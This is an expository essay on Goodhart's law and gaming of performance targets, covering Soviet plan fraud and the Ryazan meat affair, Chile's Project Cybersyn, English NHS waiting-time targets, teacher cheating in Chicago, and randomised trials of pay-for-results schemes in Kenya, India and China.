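These numbers are tiny for a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. By comparison, Soviet courts jailed more than 300,000 people in 1948 under a new law against stealing state property. But the files contain only frauds that somebody detected, reported and thought worth pursuing. In the party cases that record the size of the fraud, the typical false claim was about 16 per cent of the plan. If most lies were small, as the émigrés said, hardly any of them reached the files.

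The cases that came to light also depended on who was investigating. Half of the party investigations, but fewer than a tenth of the trials, concerned the area nearest to Moscow, where a fifth of the population lived. Only five party cases involved managers who met their plans with hidden stocks, land or workers. Émigrés had described such reserves as a manager's first protection against a bad month, so the small number probably means that managers usually kept them hidden. In all five cases an insider had complained about some other abuse.

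Harrison tried to estimate how many cases were missing from the records. If there were 17 minor frauds for every major one, and a third of the major ones came to light, the records would include about one minor fraud in a thousand. The ratio comes from surveys in which 34 per cent of scientists admitted to lesser malpractice and 2 per cent to fabricating data. Soviet managers worked under very different pressures, so the calculation illustrates how many cases the files could be missing but cannot establish how common fraud was.

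The party files are better evidence of how large frauds survived. These frauds lasted nearly eight months on average, often because officials who should have exposed them also wanted to report that the plan had been fulfilled. Goodhart noticed the same temptation among authorities that set monetary targets. Four-fifths of the party cases ended in a transfer, a reprimand or something milder, even though the average loss to the state was more than ten times as large as in the cases that went to court.

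The archives also help historians judge how far to trust Soviet growth figures. In 1956 the British economist Alec Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating". If managers exaggerate output by the same proportion every year, the reported level is too high but the growth rate is correct. Harrison's party cases, however, come in waves, which peaked during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. He concludes that cheating itself increased in these waves, because the average loss per case rose with the number of cases. A crackdown that brought in small offences officials normally ignored would have lowered the average. He thinks cheating did little to distort long-run growth rates but may have made the figures for particular years unreliable.

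### The Ryazan meat affair

The wave that peaked in 1960 led to the only plan fraud to become a national scandal. In December 1958 Khrushchev began a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which would require state deliveries to rise from 8 million tonnes a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in the rural province of Ryazan, near Moscow, made ambitious promises, and Khrushchev endorsed them in public. Other provinces then made their own.

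At first, reported deliveries rose sharply. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses, and officials counted future deliveries as already made. Provinces also passed the same meat among themselves and counted it more than once.

The same "carousel" operated on a smaller scale in Krasny Kholm, a district north-west of Moscow. In December 1958 officials there saw that they would miss a quota of 38.4 tonnes of dairy products. They told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and send people to buy butter from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold the butter back to the state for less than they had paid. This raised the district's deliveries by 1.5 tonnes without increasing the country's supply of butter.

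In Ovruch, a district of Ukraine, officials met their targets without delivering any goods. In November 1960 the state paid local farms 680,000 roubles for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes, which the farms were to store until spring. By spring the potatoes were gone, so under a penalty clause the farms paid the state buyer the retail price, 1.4 million roubles. The farms met their plan for potatoes and the buyer its plan for sales, but the farms lost 720,000 roubles and workers in eastern Ukraine went hungry.

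One province could buy its neighbours' meat, but the provinces could not all do so at once. By October 1960, Ryazan's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and owed 350 million. The affair became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, other regional leaders were disgraced, and a few people stood trial. In May the government introduced prison sentences of up to three years for false accounting.

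Harrison argues that the fraud was not the worst possible outcome. If Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more, the province would have met its promises more honestly, but consumers would have had even less meat in later years. The cheating partly protected the public from an impossible target, but it also delayed the moment when Khrushchev had to admit that the target could not be met.

### Growth under the plans

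Despite these distortions, Soviet output grew for decades. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, calls Soviet production statistics a strong illustration of Goodhart's law but does not conclude that the growth was imaginary. Official figures put average growth at 5.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 1987. The CIA and Grigorii Khanin, one of the first Soviet critics of the official statistics to get a public hearing, both estimated 3.8 per cent. Output per head rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1929 to a little more than a third in 1973. After that it grew by less than 1 per cent a year.

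Harrison and Kim argue that corruption did less harm than one might expect because managers were often loyal as well as corrupt. Managers who extracted extra money from their customers often spent it on their factory's needs rather than on themselves. A demanding plan could therefore produce both more false reports and more real output. Harrison and Kim attribute the slowdown of the 1970s mainly to easier plans, which left managers freer to pursue their own interests. Their evidence that plans became easier is mostly planners' stated intentions, because factories that missed a demanding plan tended to conceal the shortfall.

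Growth alone does not show that output targets worked, because the Soviet government also held down consumption, invested an exceptional share of resources and used force on a huge scale. The collectivisation of farming in the early 1930s led to a famine that killed millions. Between 1964 and 1973 Western Europe, where most firms had no compulsory output targets, grew about as fast as the Soviet Union. *What's measured is what matters*, an article on English health targets, describes the Soviet regime as "initially successful", which is fair if success means producing more steel and electricity. The Soviet record was much worse for goods whose value depended on quality and variety.

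### Cybersyn

Chile's Project Cybersyn, which ran from 1971 to 1973, was an attempt to manage nationalised industry without crude central quotas. Salvador Allende's socialist government had taken over much of the country's industry and needed a way to coordinate it. Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, invited Stafford Beer to design a system.

Beer wanted each plant to solve its own problems wherever it could. Engineers charted the flow of work through a plant and chose a few quantities to watch, such as output, stocks of raw materials and absenteeism. For each quantity they recorded three values. "Actuality" was the current level, "capability" was the best that the plant could do with its present resources, and "potentiality" was what it could do if investment removed its bottlenecks. Three ratios followed:

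- productivity = actuality ÷ capability
- latency = capability ÷ potentiality
- performance = actuality ÷ potentiality = productivity × latency

A plant that made 60 tonnes a day, could make 80 and might one day make 100 would have a productivity of 0.75 (60/80), a latency of 0.8 (80/100) and a performance of 0.6 (60/100). The low productivity would suggest a problem in the plant's daily running, and the latency would suggest a need for investment. Because the ratios had no units, managers could compare a textile mill with a cement works without converting everything into tonnes or roubles.

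Plants were to send in their figures daily by telex, a network of linked teleprinters, to a computer in Santiago. A program classified each unusual reading as a chance fluctuation, a sudden change or the start of a trend. This guarded against the mistake of Deming's funnel operator, who moves the funnel in response to random errors. A warning went first to the plant, which had a set time to fix the problem. If the plant failed, the warning went to the officials in charge of that branch of industry, and then to the development corporation. In the Soviet system, by contrast, every monthly shortfall counted against the manager.

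The design still left managers some reasons to cheat. A manager who persuaded the engineers that the plant's capability was 65 tonnes instead of 80 would raise its productivity from 0.75 to 0.92. The ratios also depended on the unit in which staff measured output, so a nail factory that counted tonnes could still improve its figures by making heavier nails. These weaknesses would have mattered more if the government had begun to judge managers by the ratios.

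The telex network was the most useful part. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used it to find out where goods were short and direct the trucks that were still running. This success came from fast communication and did not test Beer's ratios or his warning system. The team also built a prototype operations room, with seven swivel chairs facing screens on which officials could call up charts. Designers had to make the charts by hand, and the government never used the room for routine decisions.

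By May 1973 Cybersyn had reached only about a quarter of the nationalised firms, and the figures often arrived late. The manager of one cement works noticed that coal was running short and travelled to the mine to arrange a delivery. Cybersyn's warning of a possible shortage came several days later.

The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and the project ended. Managers had not used the ratios long enough to learn how to manipulate them, and the government had not had to decide what to do about a plant that kept reporting poor figures. Strikes, shortages and very high inflation would have hidden any effect on output anyway.

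## Comparisons of hospitals and schools with and without targets

Researchers can compare parts of the British health service with and without strict targets, whereas historians of Soviet industry have no similar country without output targets to compare it with. In 1999 the UK government gave Scotland and Wales control of their own parts of the National Health Service (NHS), which until then had followed much the same policies as England's. England soon introduced strict waiting-time targets, with severe penalties for managers who missed them, and for several years Scotland and Wales did not.

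### Star ratings

From 2001 to 2005 the government published a yearly rating, from zero to three stars, for each NHS trust in England, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulance services and other local care. The rating was based on about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" counted most, and for hospitals these were mostly about waiting times. Trusts with three stars gained more freedom from central control, while the chief executives of trusts with no stars risked dismissal.

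In *What's measured is what matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood call this regime "targets and terror". They treat it as a form of homeostatic control, in which feedback holds a measure near a set value, and argue that it rests on two assumptions.

One assumption behind targets is that the part of the work the government measures can stand for the whole. Few indicators are good enough to read like a dial. Bevan and Hood borrow the term "tin openers" for the rest, which only show where to investigate. A hospital's crude death rate is a tin opener, since a high rate may mean only that its patients were sicker.

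The other assumption is that there is little gaming. This requires most managers to be honest, and to stay honest when their jobs depend on the figures. Some were honest. In 2000 St George's, a London trust, drew attention to its own failures in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations. But Bevan and Hood expected such honesty to decline as managers learned that it harmed them. Gaming would matter less if reliable measures covered nearly all of a hospital's work, but they don't.

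A ministry that hears that a hospital has met its target can't tell which of four situations it is in:

- All is well, including the work that nobody measures.
- The measured work is good, but staff have neglected other work to achieve it. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.
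- The figure is accurate, but what staff did to reach it defeats the purpose. Family doctors had a target of seeing patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign a voter complained to Tony Blair, the prime minister, that in many places patients therefore could not book an appointment any further ahead.
- The hospital has missed the target and hidden the fact. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. Some of the cases were junior staff following a wrong procedure, but others looked deliberate.

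### Reported gains and signs of gaming

The reported gains were large. In 2002, 23 per cent of emergency patients in England spent more than four hours in the department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. Ambulance services had a target from 1996 of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. After this became a key target for star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent. By March 2003 almost nobody on the waiting list in England had been waiting more than a year for a non-emergency admission, compared with 10 per cent of the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

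Some of these reported gains were not real. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. The number of calls should fall gradually with each extra minute of response time, but the altered records showed a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to meet the target. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50 per cent, so trusts that reported reaching the same percentage of these calls within eight minutes could be providing very different services.

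According to official figures, the share of patients who got through emergency departments within four hours rose from 77 per cent in 2002 to 96 per cent in 2004–05. In a national survey, only 77 per cent of patients said they had done so in 2004–05, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. Patients' own reports therefore confirm that waits became shorter, but show a smaller improvement than the official figures.

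In surveys, doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the week when the government measured performance. Bevan and Hood count both as gaming. The extra staff did speed up care for that week's patients, but the week's figures did not represent performance during the rest of the year. Another target was that no emergency patient should wait more than 12 hours on a trolley for a hospital bed. Some hospitals responded by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

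Bevan and Hood cite studies in which between 7 and 33 per cent of trusts had gamed a target. This range is a poor guide to how common gaming was across the service, because much of the evidence came to light by chance or through particular inquiries. Nobody systematically audited the figures, although trusts supplied much of the data used to rate them. Bevan and Hood concluded that reported performance had improved dramatically, but that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine. They raised the suspicion that the government, like Soviet supervisors before it, preferred not to investigate.

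They recommended audits, random visits and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors would check. They argued for uncertainty using the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical monitor of deaths, applied later to the old records, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have stopped killing when he had reason to fear suspicion, so a monitor with a published threshold would probably have missed the murders, as Goodhart's law suggests.

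### England and Scotland

In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared changes in waiting times in England and Scotland between 1997 and 2004 to estimate the targets' effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. For example, if the share of patients waiting over a year fell by 2 percentage points in England and rose by 1 point in Scotland, the effect of the targets would be a fall of 3 points, assuming the two countries would otherwise have moved together. That assumption is reasonable here because waits in the two countries had followed similar trends before the targets.

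However, the published figures for England and Scotland were not comparable. Scotland left out several groups, including patients who had put off their treatment and patients whom doctors judged to be of low priority. In December 2002 nearly 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the published statistics covered fewer than 79,000 of them. Scotland had guaranteed that nobody would wait more than a year, with no real penalties for failure. It was keeping that guarantee by its own figures but would have broken it under English counting rules.

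Propper and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on three sets of data. In the two that gave smaller estimates, the targets cut the share of patients waiting more than six months by about 20 per cent, more than nine months by 35 per cent and more than a year by 60 per cent. Adding back the patients Scotland had left out made the effect larger. Both countries were also spending more on health. Allowing for spending or staff numbers made the estimates smaller, but they still showed shorter waits in England.

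The data in that paper could not reveal side effects, so the same team looked for them in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008). The average wait in England fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded fell by 55 days, while patients with short waits waited about a day longer. Relative to Scotland, English hospitals also added 8 per cent more patients to their lists and admitted 11 per cent more for non-emergency treatment, so they had not shortened waits by keeping people off the lists. The team found no effect on emergency admissions or the time patients spent in hospital.

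The design of the targets may have helped. In 2000 the English government announced that the maximum wait would fall in steps from 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005, whatever any one hospital achieved. A hospital that did better than this year's limit did not make its own next target harder, so its managers lacked the Soviet director's reason to hold back. They also had little to gain from leaving patients until just before the limit, because patients left waiting that long would exceed the next year's lower limit.

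Death rates showed no sign of harm. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from a typical level of 1.7 per cent. Part of this fall may reflect the extra non-emergency patients, who rarely die. The death rate after heart attacks also fell, by 2.1 points from about 16 per cent. Heart attack patients don't join a waiting list, so the waiting-list target is unlikely to have caused this fall. Some other change in English hospitals probably contributed, and it could have hidden a small amount of harm from the target.

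In a comparison of only two countries, any other change in England after 2000 could be mistaken for an effect of the targets. Propper and colleagues therefore also compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on a hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would pass the waiting-time limit that quarter unless treated. Hospitals admitted almost 1 per cent more patients for each extra percentage point in this share, which supports the result of the comparison with Scotland.

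Pressure also led to more manipulation of the lists. Hospitals could "suspend" patients who were unfit or unavailable for treatment, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or remove them from the list. Each extra point of pressure raised suspensions by about 2 per cent and removals by nearly 3 per cent. Many removals are legitimate, such as when a patient has died or has had the operation elsewhere. But a hospital's distance from its target should not affect how many of its patients die or fall ill, so managers must have caused the increase.

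Propper and colleagues think that this was either better housekeeping or manipulation on too small a scale to affect patients overall. They found no higher death rates in hospitals under more pressure. But that result covers only treated patients, and a patient whom a hospital removed from its list and never treated would not appear in any of these figures.

### England and Wales

In *Naming and shaming*, Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) similarly compared England with Wales, using quarterly figures for each hospital trust from 1999 to 2006. Spending per person rose about as fast in Wales as in England. After 2001 Wales had targets too, but the consequences of missing them were very different. In England, 12 trusts received no stars in 2001, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. In Wales, managers believed that failure brought extra money, and the Welsh government allowed some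 trusts a number of breaches without telling the public.

For an English trust with a typical waiting list, the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets each cut the number of patients waiting beyond the limit to zero. The 9-month target cut the number waiting between 9 and 12 months by 67 per cent, on top of a fall in the two years before it took effect, when hospitals had begun to prepare for it.

At first, hospitals shortened the longest waits partly by making other patients wait longer. After the 18- and 15-month targets began, the number of patients waiting between three and nine months rose. Besley and colleagues infer that hospitals were treating the longest-waiting patients first and leaving newer ones until later. They estimate that without this reordering, the average wait in the first two years would have been up to a month shorter. By the fourth year, the effect had disappeared.

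Propper and colleagues reported no evidence that hospitals reordered their lists. The share of urgent patients whom English hospitals admitted within two weeks did decline, but the decline began before the targets were introduced, so the team could not attribute it to the targets. Their result conflicts less with Besley's than it seems to, because Propper's team looked mainly at patients with urgent conditions and at complications on admission, while Besley's team counted everyone still waiting, most of whom were not urgent. Hospitals may well have delayed routine patients for a few months while still admitting urgent ones promptly.

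Besley and colleagues found little sign of harm elsewhere. Hospital death rates fell steadily in England and did not fall in Wales, though these rates leave out deaths after discharge. Besley and colleagues suggest that star ratings limited neglect because they were also based on readmissions, deaths and patient surveys, and because inspectors visited hospitals. Drawing on Propper's team, they add that it may also have helped that NHS staff agreed long waits were a disgrace, and that hospitals had several years and a lot of new money to reorganise. Many organisations that set targets have none of these advantages.

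Wales and Scotland later adopted English-style targets, both by 2005, and waits then fell in each, according to LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, an account of the influence of Bevan's research. One would expect this if the targets were responsible, but the account offers no comparison group for these falls. LSE was also making a case for the importance of Bevan's work, and Bevan had helped to develop the star ratings while working for the regulator.

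LSE also describes a parallel study of schools. Wales stopped publishing tables that ranked schools by examination results, while England continued. Pupils' grades at age 16 then fell in Wales relative to England. This evidence is less convincing than the evidence from hospitals, because schools in England were under pressure to raise those same grades. Pupils in England may have learned more, or their teachers may have concentrated on whatever improved the tables. A patient who gets an operation six months sooner, by contrast, benefits whatever the hospital's motive.

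### The spike at four hours

The four-hour target for emergency departments applied to the whole of England at once, and no systematic data on waits exist from before it came into force in 2004. Researchers therefore could not compare waits under the target with an earlier period or with English hospitals that had no target. However, hospital records show that the number of patients leaving the department rises sharply just before four hours and drops immediately afterwards. This spike did not appear at a major American hospital without such a target.

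This pattern could result from faster care, from doctors admitting patients to a ward only to end their measured wait, or from clerks recording 3 hours 58 minutes for a patient who left after 4 hours 10 minutes. These explanations have different consequences once researchers account for which patients the target affects.

| Explanation | Final digits of recorded minutes | Admissions to wards | Deaths |
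|---|---|---|---|
| Altered records | Uneven | No change | No change |
| Needless admissions | Even | More | No change |
| Faster care | Even | No change | Possibly fewer |

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2019), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye used these differences to study 24.7 million visits to English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then the target was 95 per cent, and hospitals that missed it paid about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, roughly twice the average payment for treating a patient.

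Gruber and colleagues checked for altered records by looking at the last digit of each recorded time in minutes. In unaltered records all ten digits should be about equally common, but people who invent times tend to favour some digits. They concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of records. A careful person could falsify times without favouring any digits, but many hospitals narrowly missed the target and paid the fines, which would be odd if the records were easy to change.

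They then estimated what the waits would have looked like without the spike. They assumed that the target affects only patients who stay between 3 hours and 6 hours 40 minutes, so they fitted a smooth curve to the data for everyone else and extended it across that range. Comparing the real figures with the curve, they found that the target shortened stays by an average of 21 minutes for patients in that range, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours but left before then.

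The next step was to separate a change in treatment from a change in which patients leave before four hours. Suppose that, without the target, doctors would admit 35 per cent of patients who leave in the fourth hour and 45 per cent of those who leave later. If the target brings some of the later patients forward, so that they make up 30 per cent of the fourth-hour group, the group's admission rate would become 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 45 = 38 per cent with no change in doctors' decisions. If the recorded rate is 43 per cent, the other 5 points must come from doctors admitting people they would otherwise have sent home or referred elsewhere.

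Gruber and colleagues used this method to estimate that the target raised the chance of admission by 4.6 percentage points, or 12 per cent. The extra admissions led to no measurable increase in procedures or in days spent in hospital, so hospitals probably admitted many of these patients just to end their recorded wait. The extra admissions still cost the government money, and total spending on the affected patients over 30 days rose by about 5 per cent.

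The target also reduced deaths within 30 days of the visit by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent, which is about one fewer death for every 250 affected patients. After a year the reduction had fallen to 3 per cent, mostly because more patients had died from other causes by then. The number of lives saved shrank only slightly.

Changes in record-keeping alone can't explain the fall in deaths, but the extra admissions might, if some of them helped patients. Gruber and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they compared 36 groups of diagnoses. Waits and deaths fell most for the most serious conditions, while admissions rose about equally for all. This is weak evidence on its own, because the same rise in admissions could save more lives among very sick patients. Second, they compared days when wards were crowded with quieter days. Hospitals admitted fewer extra patients on crowded days,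 but the target reduced waits and deaths by about as much. Together, the tests suggest that faster care reduced deaths.

The estimate assumes that the moved patients were similar to the others who would have stayed past four hours. Their ages were similar and their medical histories slightly worse, which would make the target look less effective than it was. The estimate also assumes that the target did not affect patients who leave within three hours, for example by leading doctors to neglect them in favour of patients near the limit. Gruber and colleagues found that doctors delayed some new arrivals when others were about to reach four hours, but only new arrivals who were likely to stay more than three hours.

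These data measure waits from when the patient enters the department, so they exclude time spent in an ambulance outside. The method also leaves out the target's long-run effects, such as changes to staffing and to the computer systems that track each patient's wait. It therefore gives a good estimate of what the four-hour limit did in a department already organised around it, but is a poor guide to what would happen if a country adopted or dropped the whole policy.

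Evidence from Australia is less clear. Its states began introducing four-hour rules in 2009. A study of 16 hospitals found less overcrowding, but according to Open Forum, it was uncertain whether fewer patients died within 30 days.

In 2022 NHS England, which runs the service, was planning to drop the target because it considered the figure arbitrary and unrelated to patients' health. Black (2022) objected in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* that long waits kill. The research behind this objection covered more than 5 million English patients. It found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED*, a trade-press report. Patients who wait that long may differ from others in ways that are not recorded, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the spike.

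The target remained, but in a looser form. NHS England's planning guidance for 2025–26 asked hospitals to get at least 78 per cent of emergency patients through within four hours by March 2026. In September 2025 the government also brought back rankings, publishing league tables of trusts and again giving more freedom to those at the top.

Gruber's results may not carry over to these conditions, because they come from years when hospitals' scores were close to 95 per cent. When a fifth of patients stay longer than four hours, a hospital can raise its score by concentrating on those who might still leave within the limit. Treating a patient who has already been there for five hours can't improve the score, but the English research on delayed admissions suggests that such patients are in the most danger.

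### Cheating teachers in Chicago

School test records can also show when someone has altered them. In the 1990s Chicago began to penalise schools in which too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and to hold back pupils who scored below a cut-off. Besides teaching to the test, teachers could improve results by changing pupils' answer sheets, supplying correct answers, or obtaining the questions in advance, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*.

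In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt developed an algorithm that looks for two signs of teacher cheating in the same classroom. The first is an unexpected jump in scores that disappears the following year. Pupils should keep most of a gain that came from learning, but marks that a teacher has added vanish when the class moves to another teacher. The second is an odd pattern of answers, such as several pupils giving the same answers to a run of consecutive questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

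Either sign can occur without cheating, so the algorithm relies on how often they occur together. Suppose 1,000 classrooms are ranked by how suspicious their scores are, and again by how suspicious their answers are. If the two signs were unrelated, only two or three classrooms would be in the top 50 of both rankings. If 15 are, a teacher or administrator has probably cheated in about 12 of them.

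Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because a teacher who changes a few scattered answers, or lets pupils see the questions beforehand, may leave no trace. Cheating also responded strongly to quite small changes in incentives. The American teaching research organisation NCTQ (2003) notes that high stakes led to cheating particularly in the lowest-performing classrooms, where teachers had the most to fear from a cut-off.

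*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes a check of the researchers' method. In spring 2002, the school system retested more than 100 classrooms that they had helped to select. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms where the algorithm had flagged likely cheating. Some fall was to be expected, because exceptionally high scores are usually due partly to luck. But other classrooms with equally large gains and no suspicious answers kept their gains on the retest, so luck does not explain the difference.

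## Randomised trials of pay for measured results

Other changes in English hospitals made it hard to isolate the effect of the waiting-time targets. A randomised trial avoids this problem by using a lottery to decide which schools or workers are offered a reward. With enough of them in each group, the groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody has recorded. If their results then differ by more than chance can explain, the offer of a reward caused the difference.

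Researchers can isolate the effect of a reward only if they treat the rewarded and unrewarded groups alike in every other way. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) offered Chinese factory workers a bonus for quantity, and output rose about 26 per cent above its earlier level. Output also rose by 9 per cent when workers received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The bonus therefore added about 16 per cent, and comparing output before and after would have exaggerated its effect.

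### Rewarding teachers for test scores

Two trials rewarded primary school teachers for their pupils' test scores and also gave the pupils tests that did not count towards the reward. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 schools in western Kenya. A Dutch charity ran a prize scheme in 50 of them, chosen at random, in 1998 and 1999. Teachers in 24 of the 50 schools won prizes for either the best or the most improved results in the district examinations. The prizes, which included suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth 21 to 43 per cent of a teacher's monthly salary.

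Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied 300 government schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, from 2005 to 2007. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on their own pupils' progress in maths and Telugu, the local language. In another 100, it depended on the whole school's progress, and the remaining 100 had no bonuses. Teachers earned 500 rupees for each percentage point by which average scores improved, though in the first year the first 5 points did not count. The average bonus was about 3 per cent of annual salary. All 300 schools had the same tests, feedback and unannounced visits. Muralidharan and Sundararaman also found that the schools without bonuses did no better than others that had no such testing or feedback, so measurement alone had no effect on scores.

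The table shows the effects after two years. Test results are in standard deviations, and a gain of 0.1 would move a pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

| Outcome | Kenya | Andhra Pradesh |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that counted | +0.14 | +0.27 in maths, +0.17 in language |
| Tests that did not count | −0.02 | +0.11 in science, +0.18 in social studies |
| Teacher attendance | No detectable change | No detectable change |

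In Kenya, the score that decided the prizes rose by 0.22 standard deviations, more than the examination marks did. To discourage teachers from letting pupils drop out, the charity counted a pupil who missed the examination as scoring 15 out of 100 in most subjects and zero in English. The dropout rate did not change, but the share of pupils who sat the examination rose by 7 percentage points. Candidates scored 38 on average, while absentees counted as about 13, so each extra candidate added about 25 points to the school's total. Seven more candidates per 100 pupils therefore raised the average by about 1.8 points, or 0.14 standard deviations. This was about two-thirds of the rise in the prize score, and higher marks accounted for the rest.

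Some of the higher marks probably came from better examination technique. Head teachers reported more preparation sessions, and on one of the charity's tests pupils gained more on multiple-choice questions than on those requiring a written answer. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the prizes, but pupils reported no increase.

Glewwe and colleagues concluded that the scheme produced narrow gains and little broader learning. However, their estimates were imprecise, and even the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded tests was not statistically significant. The trial therefore does not rule out moderate gains in broader learning, and it found no sign that other learning suffered.

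The gains in Andhra Pradesh were broader. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on new questions as well as repeated ones, and on questions that tested familiar skills in an unfamiliar way. Better reading and arithmetic probably also helped them in the unrewarded subjects, science and social studies. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman allowed for pupils' progress in maths and language, the bonus made almost no further difference to those subjects. Commenting on an earlier version of the study, Glewwe and colleagues had suggested that examination technique might explain the gains there. Later results make this less likely, because in five of six comparisons pupils' gains on multiple-choice questions did not differ significantly from their gains on other questions.

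It is less clear what the Indian teachers did differently. Those offered bonuses were absent as often as those who were not, and classroom observers saw no difference in their teaching. In interviews, 16 per cent of teachers in bonus schools mentioned extra classes outside school hours, compared with 5 per cent in the other schools, and 30 per cent mentioned practice tests, compared with 14 per cent. The Kenyan homework claims are a reason to be careful with such answers, but pupils of the Indian teachers who reported these activities tended to make more progress.

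The bonuses also compared well with other ways of spending the money. Muralidharan and Sundararaman gave another 200 schools either an extra teacher or a grant for materials. Scores rose by 0.09 standard deviations in those schools and by 0.22 in the bonus schools, although the bonuses cost about a quarter less.

### Paying for attendance and output

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) reports a trial that paid teachers for turning up. Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, ran village schools with one teacher and about 20 pupils each, so a school closed whenever its teacher was away. In September 2003 it gave cameras with tamper-proof clocks to teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day. A day counted as worked if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight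 children. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days' work and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in 56 other schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month.

Over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent on 21 per cent of unannounced visits, compared with 42 per cent for the others. Of the 1,337 cases with both a visit record and photographs, only 54 involved a teacher who was missing in the middle of a day that the photographs showed as worked.

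When the school was open, visitors found the teachers teaching just as often, so the teachers had not offset their better attendance by teaching less. Their pupils received about 30 per cent more days of instruction, and after a year their test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher. After two and a half years, the pupils were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a formal primary school, which required passing a test.

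The cameras and the new pay scheme arrived together, so random assignment alone can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues used the 10-day threshold to separate them. A teacher who had worked only five days, with five left in the month, would get 500 rupees whether or not he came to school again. On the first day of the next month, attendance began to affect his pay again, although the camera had been recording him throughout. Attendance by such teachers jumped at the start of the month, while attendance by those who had already passed 10 days did not. Their model of the daily records predicted that, without the financial incentive, teachers with cameras would have been absent about as often as teachers without cameras. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from the pay.

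In the Chinese factories, the quality of the work, which the bonus did not reward, fell. Hong and colleagues studied 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and satellite-navigation devices in five factories in Fujian province. The factories normally inspected no more than 5 per cent of the products and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to check every item secretly and trace its defects to the worker. After a baseline period, half of the workers had the bonus for about a day while the others received the encouraging letter, and then the groups swapped. Workers earned the bonus for each item above an hourly target, and it averaged about 40 per cent of base pay.

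The defect rate was 0.9 per cent in the baseline period, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus. The researchers' main estimate is that the bonus raised defects by 72 per cent compared with the letter, but the raw average was only about a third higher. The larger figure comes from an analysis of logarithms, which required adding a tiny number to every reading because a quarter were zero. Comparisons of each worker's performance under the two conditions make it fairly clear that quality fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

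The loss of quality was small compared with the gain in quantity. In a job with one possible defect per item, a worker who had made 1,000 items, 12 of them faulty, would now make 1,160, about 19 of them faulty. Whether the factory benefits depends on the cost of a faulty clock and the cost of the bonus, which raised pay by a larger percentage than output.

Workers on an hourly wage accounted for most of the change. Their output rose by 29 per cent compared with the letter, and their defects rose sharply. Workers already paid by the item produced only 4 per cent more, with no detectable change in defects. They may already have been working close to their limit. But the factories had chosen their own wage systems, so other differences between the factories could also explain the result.

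### Why the results differ

An important difference is that the rewarded work in the Rajasthan and Andhra Pradesh schools did not have to displace unrewarded teaching, whereas a worker who packs clocks faster has less time to check each one. The Rajasthan teachers gave up time they would otherwise have spent on farming or housework, and once they were at school, teaching took little extra effort. In Andhra Pradesh, some of the extra work took place outside school hours.

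The measures also differed in how closely they tracked the goal. Teacher attendance is only an input to learning, but a school with one teacher has no lessons when that teacher is absent. Attendance would probably be a weaker proxy for learning in the Kenyan schools, where teachers were absent from school 20 per cent of the time but from class 27 per cent. Glewwe and colleagues saw many teachers drinking tea in the staff room during lessons.

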